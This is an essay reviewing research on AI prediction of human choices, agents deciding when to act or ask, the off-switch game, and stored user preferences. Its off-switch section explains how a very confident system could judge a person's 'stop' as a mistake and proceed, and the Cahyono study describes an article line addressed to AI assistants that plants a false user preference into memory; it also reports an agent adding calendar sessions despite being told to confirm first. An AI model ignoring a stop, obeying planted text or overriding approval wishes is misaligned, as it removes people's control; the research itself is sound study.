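Some people respond to a predictor in the opposite way, by giving something up to fit a prediction they haven't seen. The evidence comes from an experiment based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes the standard version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined you. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

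The simple argument for taking both boxes is that the million dollars is either there or it isn't, and in each case you get 1,000 dollars more by taking both. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, supports this choice. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence of. If the predictor is right with probability $R$, people who take one box get on average $R \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars, and people who take both get $(1-R) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$. By this measure, taking one box is better whenever $R$ is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

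Philosophers have disagreed about the answer for 57 years. Neal argues for taking both boxes against any predictor that could exist today. He would take one box only if the predictor simulated a person's thoughts so closely that the person couldn't tell whether they were real or the simulation.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the puzzle into four experiments with 1,305 people. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A always held one dollar. The researchers told participants that an AI had predicted their choice, and that Box B held three dollars if the AI expected them to take only Box B and nothing if it expected them to take both. They also told them that nothing they did now could change the contents. In the comparison groups, a random device set the contents of Box B. The third experiment used imagined situations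 instead of boxes.

| Study | Version | Gave up the sure reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | AI | 41% |
| | Random wheel | 26% |
| 2 (601 people) | AI, no conversation | 45% |
| | AI, after a conversation | 42% |
| | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 3 (303 people, imagined situations) | Human expert | 36.6% |
| | AI | 26.7% |
| | No prediction | 10.6% |

In the first two studies combined, believing that an AI had made a prediction raised the share of people who gave up the dollar from about 18 to 43 per cent. The odds of giving it up, meaning the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who kept it, rose by a factor of 3.39.

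The AI didn't actually predict anything. In the first study, for example, the researchers had programmed it to "predict" one box every time. In the second, some participants first talked briefly with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, which was instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, and to finish by claiming that it knew what they would do. The conversation had no measurable effect, so the word "AI" was enough to change people's choices.

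Naito and Shirado estimate that taking only Box B, as 43 per cent of people did, cut average earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent compared with a group in which everybody takes both boxes. The loss is 10.7 per cent if Box B is always full, because those people get three dollars instead of four. It is 42.9 per cent if Box B is always empty, because they get nothing instead of one dollar. Some people also took only Box B when a random device filled it, so belief in the AI accounts for only part of the loss.

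In one of the imagined situations, a phone company offers a cheaper plan to customers it predicts will use little data. It has already decided whether to offer you the plan when you get a coupon for free data. Taking the coupon can't affect the decision, but some people declined it. In these situations, predictions by human experts had a larger effect than predictions by an AI, with odds 1.67 times as high, so the effect isn't limited to AI. Some participants said they preferred a human predictor.

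It is less clear why people gave up the money. Naito and Shirado think that belief in the AI shifts people towards evidential reasoning, so that they treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. With these smaller prizes, that reasoning favours one box only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time:

$$3p > 1 + 3(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Participants in the second study thought the AI would be right about 62 per cent of the time on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took two. A statistical model that mixed both kinds of reasoning fitted the choices best. But under that model, the probability that people in the AI groups were more inclined to link their choice to the prediction was only 83 per cent, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive.

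Some people may have been confused. A few said they took one box to do the opposite of what the AI expected, but if the AI had expected them to take both, Box B was empty and they got nothing. The random groups control for confusion about the boxes, but not for confusion that arises when people try to outguess a predictor. Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the result, because people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar. Belief in free will made no difference to whether people gave it up.

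The fourth study repeated the choice five times with 201 people, who saw the prediction and the contents of the boxes after each round. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the rest. Its accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed.

The rise came from the group in which it always predicted two boxes. Box B was always empty for these people, so more and more of them took both boxes to get the sure dollar, which made the prediction come true. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The mechanism may be ordinary, since anyone would learn to stop betting on an empty box, but the box was empty because of the prediction. Similarly, a lender who predicts that a customer won't take out a large loan, and therefore never offers her one, makes the prediction come true.

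In the last round, 30.6 per cent of this group still took only Box B. That is twice the share in the second study's random groups, but those people chose only once. Some of those who persisted may have thought the box was bound to be full eventually.

### Choices without the surprises

A system that makes the choice itself can change the outcome even if nobody believes its predictions. Suppose Maria watches a thriller on seven evenings out of ten and a documentary on the other three, in no particular pattern. An agent that always picks the likelier film would match her choice 70 per cent of the time, but she would never see a documentary. An agent that picked at random in her proportions would still show her documentaries, but would match her choice only 58 per cent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

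Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, looked for this kind of narrowing. Their first study used 110,000 page follows by 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs, both as a generic agent and as a personalised one. The generic agent had no information about the user, while the personalised agent had her age, her gender, ten other pages she followed and a short profile based on her posts. The researchers compared the agents' picks with a random pick from each pair.

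Their second study used newer models and real choices. In it, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 items each, and the agents chose the same number of items for them. This time the personalised agent had a profile based on the person's ChatGPT history.

The table shows how much the agents' choices differed from the comparison in each study, measured as Cohen's $d$. Negative numbers mean the agents' choices were more popular or less varied. Variety of topics is how evenly the choices were spread over categories such as music and sport. In the first study, psychological variety is how much the typical personality of a page's followers differed from page to page. In the second, it is how far apart the items were in a numerical representation of their content.

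| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook pages, compared with random picks** | | |
| How unusual the choices were | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| **Films, books and podcasts, compared with people's choices** | | |
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Psychological variety | +0.29 | −0.18 |

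The generic agent made people more alike in both studies, and the effect was very large in the second. It favoured popular options, much as digital twins tend towards the average. The personalised agent kept people more distinct from each other but tended to give each person a narrower range of choices.

The Facebook results are the weaker evidence because they compare the agent's picks with random ones. The user already followed both pages in every pair, so nobody knows which she would have picked. Anyone with consistent tastes, including the user, would probably choose a narrower set of pages than random selection would. The comparison with people's own choices is fairer, and in it the personalised agent reduced only one of the two kinds of variety, by a small amount. It also chose less popular items than people did, whereas flattening would favour popular ones.

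The losses grew when an agent picked items one at a time instead of all at once, and when it used a person's earlier choices of the same kind, such as her films, instead of a general profile. But agents that used those earlier choices also best matched how varied or unusual each person's own choices were. When agents had only a general profile, people with unusual tastes were hardly more likely than others to get unusual picks. An agent given Maria's film history may therefore match her tastes most closely but also make the most repetitive picks.

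### Looking accurate without knowing more

When a system chooses Maria's films, it also affects the record that developers use to judge and retrain it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They also define a kind of balance, performative stability. Let $D(\theta)$ stand for how people behave when model $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong prediction. A model $\theta^*$ is stable if

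$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

In words, no other model would fit people's behaviour better while $\theta^*$ is in use, so retraining it on fresh data changes nothing. Announcing 60 per cent to the Maria who resists a little is a simple example, and the successive corrections that led to that figure work like rounds of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining settles on such a model. It wouldn't settle with a person who reverses every prediction.

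A model can be stable without having learned much about people. In a later review with the same short title, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways a system can lower its error. It can learn what people do, or it can steer them towards what it predicted. They use "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people.

Suppose a video service has 100 viewers, each equally likely to choose a thriller or a documentary. A system randomly labels 50 of them thriller fans and 50 documentary fans. If it only records its predictions, it is right half the time. If it instead starts the predicted film automatically, and 80 per cent of viewers keep watching whatever is playing, its accuracy rises to 80 per cent. The correlation between predictions and choices across viewers rises from zero to 0.60, three times that of the Columbia twins, even though the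 system has no information about the viewers.

So once a system acts on its predictions, even the measure that best detects knowledge of individuals isn't reliable by itself. The service can check by making predictions for everyone but starting the film for only a random half. In the other half, the random labels would be right about 50 per cent of the time, and the 30-point difference would measure how much the system steers people.

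Acting on a prediction can also make a system look less accurate than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict illness partly to prevent it. Similarly, if a system flags someone as likely to carry out an attack and a counsellor talks them out of it, the record shows a prediction that didn't come true, just as it would for a false alarm. If a developer retrains the system on that record, it learns to classify similar people as safe and may not flag them next time.

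### Months and years

Over time, the two effects could reinforce each other. After a month of automatically chosen thrillers, Maria's viewing history contains no documentaries. An assistant that relies on stored preferences would then predict with more confidence than before that she wants a thriller, and its past predictions would seem correct.

These experiments don't show whether Maria herself would come to prefer thrillers. Nobody in Matz and colleagues' studies lived with the agents' choices. The Facebook users never saw them, and the people who chose films kept their own lists. Naito and Shirado's participants made at most five choices, in sessions of about 15 minutes with a few dollars at stake, and the AI had no real skill for them to rely on. Neither set of experiments can show that people's choices become narrower or more predictable after a year with such a system.

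People might not keep going along with an agent's predictions. Someone whose agent picks a thriller every evening may grow tired of thrillers and switch it off, just as many people in the five-round study stopped leaving the dollar behind once it cost them money. An accurate system might influence people more than a fake one, as Naito and Shirado suggest, or people might notice its mistakes more because they expect few.

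To find out whether an agent changes people's tastes or only the record of their choices, researchers could give it to a random half of a large group for a year, then take it away and let everyone choose for themselves. The agent would have changed its users' tastes if they went on choosing thrillers, but only the record if they went straight back to documentaries.

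## When a system should act on a prediction and when it should ask

An agent that chooses Maria's films could ask her what she wants to watch, but asking every evening would save her little effort. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which choices are worth asking about.

### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose a system predicts that Maria wants a reminder about a dentist's appointment. Let $p$ be the chance that the prediction is right, $b$ what she gains if the system acts and is right, $l$ what she loses if it acts and is wrong, and $c$ what it costs her to be asked. If the system acts, she gets $pb - (1-p)l$ on average. If it asks, she tells it what she wants, it does that, and she gets $b - c$. Acting is better only when

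$$pb - (1-p)\,l > b - c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-p)(b+l) < c$$

The left side of the second inequality is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the total loss from it, including the harm and the benefit she missed.

The table shows how sure the system must be if the right action is worth 1 to Maria and a question costs her 0.2.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Act without asking if $p$ is above |
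|---|---|---|
| Sending a reminder | 1 | 90% |
| Ordering a week's groceries | 10 | 98.2% |
| Cancelling a flight | 100 | 99.8% |

A system that is 95 per cent sure should send the reminder but ask before cancelling the flight. Cancelling without asking would leave Maria about 4 worse off on average, while asking would leave her 0.8 better off.

The system can also do nothing, which is worth 0 here. If it would have to wake her at three in the morning to ask, the harm of asking might be 5, which is more than the right action is worth. In that case it should leave the flight alone until breakfast.

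The size of the loss is often harder to know than the chance of a mistake. Cancelling Maria's flight may mean a loss of 100 if she is going on holiday and far more if she is going to a funeral, and a system that doesn't know why she is travelling can't tell which loss applies. The company running the system may also choose numbers that serve its own interests. If customers leave when an app asks too many questions, but bear the losses from its mistakes themselves, the company has a reason to overstate $c$ and understate $l$.

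### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that Maria's answer is reliable. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with chance $e$, perhaps because she taps "yes" without reading. Acting then beats asking when

$$(1-p-e)(b+l) < c$$

If she answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the threshold for cancelling the flight without asking falls from 99.8 to 94.8 per cent. The system would do better to reduce her mistakes, by naming the flight and the money she would lose in its question, than to cancel when it is only 95 per cent sure. Many of the reversals in repeated-choice experiments came from near ties, where a wrong answer does little harm.

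The rule also assumes that $p$ is calibrated. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to predictions like this one, but only 99 per cent of them are right. It will cancel the flight, and on average Maria will be slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. When mistakes are expensive, overconfidence of less than one percentage point can make acting the wrong choice.

Finally, the rule leaves out any value $v$ that Maria places on making the decision herself. With $v$ included, acting is better than asking only when $(1-p)(b+l) < c - v$. When $v$ is larger than $c$, as it might be for an anniversary present, no prediction is accurate enough to justify acting. The rule can help a system use the authority Maria has delegated to it well, but can't extend that authority.

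### What is known about calibration

A threshold of 99.8 per cent is very hard to check. A system that accurate makes about 2 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time makes about 10. Researchers would need many hundreds of comparable decisions to tell the two systems apart, more than Maria's flight cancellations could provide.

Calibration checks have to pool decisions from many people, which can hide errors about particular people. A system that gives every customer the same 95 per cent chance of wanting reminders can be calibrated and still be wrong every time about the same 5 per cent of customers. Under the rule, it would send reminders to everybody.

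Few studies have directly measured how well calibrated language models are about individual people. In the 2025 research on GPT-4o-mini, the model's probabilities were often skewed, but it was a small model working from short descriptions. Digital twins have mostly been scored on accuracy and correlation. The Columbia twins' weak accuracy about individuals suggests that they would rarely have good grounds for near certainty about what makes one person different.

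Some systems already use confidence to decide whether to ask. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a digital twin that fills in surveys. It predicts a participant's answers to 43 questions from her demographics and earlier answers. If the model assigns a predicted answer a probability above 75 per cent, the twin fills it in. Otherwise the participant answers the question herself.

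Under the rule, 75 per cent is the right threshold if the inconvenience of asking a question equals a quarter of $b + l$. That might be reasonable for a dull survey, but only if predictions to which the model assigns a 75 per cent probability are right three times in four. Post-training tends to make these probabilities overconfident. Researchers could check by having participants also answer a random sample of the questions that the twin was confident about, without showing them its answers. Without such a sample, a system that asks only below its threshold would collect no answers above it, so researchers couldn't check whether the threshold was right.

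There are other ways to get a confidence score. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares the probabilities of the words in an answer with three alternatives:

- The model states how likely its answer is to be close enough.
- The researchers run the model several times and count how often its answers agree.
- The model judges whether its own answer is true, and the researchers read off the probability it gives to "True".

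Agreement between repeated runs can be misleading for predictions about people, because a model that relies on a stereotype may give the same wrong answer every time.

Researchers can also estimate how far a model's simulated average for a population might be from the real one, as *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) does. That would help a company decide how many reminders to prepare, but the company still wouldn't know whether Maria wants one.

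### Twenty decisions in a row

An agent that arranges a trip makes many small decisions, and a good success rate on each can still give a poor result overall. If it makes 20 independent decisions and gets each right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of getting every decision right, a system would need to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time on each one.

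This matters when one mistake can affect the other decisions. If the 20 decisions are reminders about unrelated things, the agent will make one mistake on average, and sending them all is still better than asking 20 questions. If they are parts of one trip, a single wrong date can spoil the rest, so the agent should treat the whole plan as one prediction with a 36 per cent chance of being right and show it to Maria before booking anything. Checking one complete itinerary may take her much less effort than answering 20 separate questions.

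Real decisions are rarely independent. Suppose all 20 decisions depend on the assumption that Maria is travelling for pleasure, which has a 95 per cent chance of being true. The agent then gets everything right 95 per cent of the time and everything wrong the other 5 per cent. The average number of mistakes is still one, but a single question at the start about why she is travelling would prevent them all.

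### The off-switch game

The act-or-ask rule is closely related to the question of whether a robot would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which the robot moves first. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it goes ahead. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only she knows for certain whether its action would be good for her.

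Suppose the action has a 0.9 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.1 chance of being worth −50. Acting is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −50, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$ on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even if nobody has ordered it to.

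The person in this game can only allow or stop the action, so when she stops a mistake, she gets 0 rather than the value of the right alternative. The advantage of waiting over acting is therefore $(1-p)\,l$, or 5, and doesn't include the $b$ in the act-or-ask rule.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Switching off | Letting the person decide | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
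| 50% | −20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | −2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The last column shows the gain from letting her decide, compared with the better of acting and switching off. The gain is largest when the robot expects those two options to turn out about equally well. It disappears when the robot is certain, because she would make the same choice as the robot. If waiting has any drawback, a robot that is certain will act without waiting for her.

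Suppose the person can also make the wrong decision, with chance $e$, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. In the 90 per cent case, letting her decide is worth $9 - 14e$, which beats acting without asking if she is wrong less than about 36 per cent of the time. In the 99 per cent case, she has to be wrong less than about 5 per cent of the time. As the robot becomes more confident, a lower rate of human error is enough to make ignoring her look worthwhile.

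*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain and knows that she makes mistakes. But a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring to her and is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

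### A system with nothing left to learn

A system's certainty comes from its model of the person, and the model can be wrong. Suppose a robot is 99.9 per cent sure that its action is good and believes that the person presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, and she then presses "stop".

The robot estimates that 99,900 of every 100,000 such actions are good, and that she would stop 4,995 of them by mistake. The other 100 are bad, and she would stop 95 of them. Fewer than 2 in 100 of her stops would therefore be correct, and going ahead despite her objection is worth nearly 9 on average. Her objection looks like a mistake for the same reason that most police flags are wrong when violence is rare.

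Suppose a robot is 99.9 per cent sure that a woman wants it to go ahead with a task, but she says "stop". If that figure is correct, the robot does well to go ahead. But it may have learned from a record that left out something she cares about. More data of the same kind would then only make it surer, and her "stop" may be the last evidence that could correct it. A system that listens only because it is uncertain has no reason to listen once it expects to learn nothing more. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

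One response is to build systems that never become so certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes that developers shouldn't use models that fail to account for uncertainty, and leaves open whether developers could give systems starting assumptions that favour deferring to people. Keeping systems uncertain helps, but a person's control then depends on the system keeping the right amount of doubt.

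Another response is to treat Maria's "stop" as a decision and not only as evidence. If she tells an agent not to cancel her flight, she has withdrawn its authority to cancel it, and she doesn't have to convince it that she is probably right. The off-switch game better explains why an uncertain system would ask than why any system should obey.

### Which questions are worth asking

When a system should ask a question, it should ask about the choice where guessing would do the most harm on average, which may not be the choice it is least sure of. Suppose Maria asks an assistant to book a trip. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she wants a window seat, and it is 95 per cent sure that she wants to fly from the nearest airport. If a wrong seat would cause her 1 unit of harm and a wrong airport would cause her 300, guessing causes an average of 0.5 units of harm for the seat and 15 for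 the airport, so the assistant should ask about the airport.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that applies this idea. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The system then generates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much each answer would improve its action. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

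REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has preferences she doesn't mention at first, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks before the food. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of her preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it did about as well as that assistant while asking an eleventh as many questions.

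So asking more doesn't necessarily give people more of what they want. But even the best version left more than 40% of the user's preferences unsatisfied, which is far from any threshold in the act-or-ask rule.

In another test, the assistants had to answer ambiguous questions. When the user could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and relied on her corrections, while the other methods asked more. Ordinary reasoning models also did badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, for example, rarely asked anything once its reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think that such models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. Improving a model's problem solving therefore may not help it notice when it should ask.

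Language models simulated the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is reasonable support for the simulation. But a simulated user always has a settled preference and never gets tired of questions.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, point out that a probability doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. Suppose a home assistant gives a 70 per cent chance that Maria wants the blinds closed. If it has no records of her habits and bases the figure on the 70 per cent of other people who close theirs, it can learn a lot by asking whether she usually likes them closed. If it has a year of records showing that she closes them on seven afternoons out of ten, her answer to that question would add nothing useful.

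Asking is more useful when one answer settles several decisions. If it settles $n$ decisions, asking is better than guessing when $n(1-p)(b+l)$ is greater than $c$. At 95 per cent confidence, guessing about one reminder loses 0.1 on average, while asking loses 0.2. But if the system asks Maria once whether she always wants reminders, asking is better by the third appointment, because three guesses would lose 0.3 on average. Her answer is also a simple form of delegation, since she has told the system what to do.

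An and colleagues suggest that if Maria's choices keep varying, the system should stop looking for one fixed preference. It could alternate between options she accepts, choose the easiest to undo, or ask only when the consequences are large. They also suggest that users could limit how often the system asks, and that it should say what its predictions are based on, for example that she accepted the same suggestion on the last three workdays. That would help Maria correct the system more than being told only that it is "72 per cent confident". An and colleagues did not test these proposals.

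### The cost of asking too often

Each question takes a little of Maria's time, and too many can make her answer less carefully. If an agent asks her to confirm 50 harmless actions, she may approve the 51st, which cancels her flight, without reading it. In the rule, unnecessary questions raise $e$, the chance that she answers wrongly, and so reduce the value of the necessary ones.

People also differ in how much confirmation they want. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated users who had been given 31 different preferences about how an agent should work with them, such as how often it should ask for confirmation. The users revealed these preferences only through their behaviour. When the agents adapted to the preferences, ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6 per cent on average. The gain ranged from 3.6 per cent for Kimi K2 to 11.6 per cent for Gemini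 3 Flash. Language models both played the users and gave the ratings, so this is weak evidence about how much real people would notice.

Asking too little can also do harm beyond the immediate mistake. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had 30 students and professionals read week-long records of an agent working for someone. In one record, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first one day, but on another it adds a useful session to an empty slot without asking, then reports what it did.

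Participants' trust still dropped by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale across the records when the agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about approval, and rose by 1.27 points when it started respecting them again. In records where the agent overstepped once and then behaved well, trust fell from 4.43 to 3.43 by the end, even though participants rated the agent's last action as entirely appropriate.

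A correct action can therefore be worth less than $b$ if the person didn't want the system to act without asking. In the language class, though, the user had given an explicit instruction, so trust may have fallen because the agent disobeyed. People might react less strongly to an agent that acts when nobody has told it whether to ask. The participants were also judging somebody else's agent from a written record.

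Language models that judged agents' behaviour rated it much more favourably. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for how understandable it was and 4.60 for competence, but it took the degree of initiative the user wanted only 52 per cent of the time. The other models did so between 39 and 51 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on such judges could build an agent that completes tasks well but regularly takes more initiative than users want.

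### Preparing, suggesting and undoing

A system has other options besides acting alone and interrupting with a question. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels of initiative. An agent can prepare something without showing it or changing anything, suggest it for the person to review, or carry it out.

Preparation is useful when the work takes much longer than the decision. If an airline cancels Maria's flight overnight, the agent can find a replacement and fill in the booking form while she sleeps. In the morning she can book the flight with one tap. If the prediction was wrong, she has lost almost nothing, because the agent hasn't spent her money or contacted anyone.

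Timing matters to people too. Oh and colleagues' participants accepted correct help only 26.7 per cent of the time when it competed with what the user was doing, but accepted help prepared during the user's inactive hours 97.8 per cent of the time, even when it needed correcting the next day. The overnight work neither interrupted the user nor took computing power from her own tasks. Even when help didn't compete for computing power and would take only ten minutes to review, 64.4 per cent preferred the agent to wait.

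Suggesting an option takes more of Maria's time than preparing one, because she has to read the suggestion, and it may also influence her. Because of the default effect, some people will accept a choice on a filled-in form that they wouldn't have made on a blank one. This hardly matters for a replacement flight, but for a vote or a medical decision, the system should show the options without selecting one.

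An agent can also act and let the person undo it. Suppose that undoing a mistake costs Maria $k$, including the trouble of noticing it, and that she notices in time with chance $q$. If the system does the right thing after she corrects it, acting beats asking when

$$(1-p)\big[qk + (1-q)(b+l)\big] < c$$

Suppose a mistake would do her 100 units of harm, $p$ is 95 per cent, $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.2. If undoing the mistake is a burden of 0.5 units and she notices it 99 per cent of the time, the left side is about 0.08 and the agent can go ahead. If she notices it only 90 per cent of the time, the left side is about 0.53 and the agent should ask.

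An "undo" button therefore helps only if the person sees it before it expires. A free cancellation period protects Maria if the agent tells her about the booking straight away, but not if the message sits unread among 40 others. Reversing an action also doesn't always reverse its effects. If an agent turns down a job offer on Maria's behalf and she withdraws the refusal a day later, the employer may already have offered the job to someone else.

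### Wishes that nobody expressed

An assistant with memory can apply something it believes about a user to decisions she has never discussed with it. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested how stored preferences affect five inexpensive models. The test includes 20 questions that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy life insurance for a fixed term or for life. A good answer sets out the considerations on each side. With only neutral facts in memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3 per cent of answers.

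In one version, the user asked the model to summarise a news article. The article contained a line, addressed to AI assistants, that described the user as preferring short answers without warnings. The model then wrote notes about the user, which were in its memory when it later answered an unrelated question.

| Model | Neutral memory | User had asked for short answers | Preference planted by the article |
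|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0–3% | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–3% | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0–3% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0–3% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0–3% | 3% | 0% |

The figures are the share of answers in which the model decided for the user. DeepSeek and Gemini saved the planted preference every time. Haiku never did, and GPT-6 Luna saved a note about brevity in 13 per cent of cases, but never the part about warnings. So models can avoid saving planted preferences, and they seem to differ largely in whether they accept a sentence on a web page as evidence of what the user wants.

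The middle column is more troubling in ordinary use because the user really did have the preference. Liking short answers isn't the same as asking the model to make your decisions, but when Gemini had that preference in memory and a user asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two small children, it told her to take the train.

The models also turned single remarks into general traits. In another version, a user organising a garage or planning a menu mentioned that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms. Most models recorded this nearly every time, and GPT-6 Luna's note recommended gentle, reassuring language. Later answers on other subjects left out important information somewhat more often, although part of the increase came from having any earlier conversation, whatever its content.

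Cahyono reduced the problem by having a model list the points the user must know, then read her profile and write a simplified answer. When the model's memory described an anxious user who likes brevity, and she asked it to keep things simple, this cut the share of answers in which the model made the decision for her from 60 to 15 per cent for DeepSeek and from 40 per cent to zero for Haiku. The method takes one extra call to the model, and the user doesn't have to answer any questions.

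The test has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions, other models graded the answers, and Cahyono was the only human who reviewed the scenarios. Each figure for the planted preference is based on 40 answers. Cahyono also didn't show that the shorter answers harm people. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and said what it would do next, its plans were harmful or uninformed in 20 to 23 per cent of cases, regardless of what was in memory. That result may not hold for people, because many of them can't fill in missing warnings from their own knowledge as a capable language model can.

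### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to treat users' decisions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly gives Claude considerations to weigh instead of detailed rules. The January 2026 version says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It advises particular caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. This advice is close to a verbal statement of the act-or-ask rule, with Claude estimating $p$, $l$ and $c$ itself.

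OpenAI's Model Spec has long given similar advice. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

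OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI describes agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

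Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example of OpenAI's Model Spec guidance on inferred wishes, in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets her correct it. Under the Spec, users can ask a model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

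Stating assumptions openly is a good middle course, because Maria can correct "I assumed you still want predictable hours" without having to answer a question first. But the job example is an easy case, because she stated the priority herself and the model is only comparing offers. It would be harder if the model had inferred the priority from her tone or were about to decline an offer on her behalf. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the revision as a whole. He finds it much like the old version in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

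Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. In Cahyono's results, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes decided for users who had only said that they liked short answers. GPT-6 Luna rarely did, but when users added "please keep it simple" to a question about their own priorities, it made the choice for them in 30 per cent of its answers.
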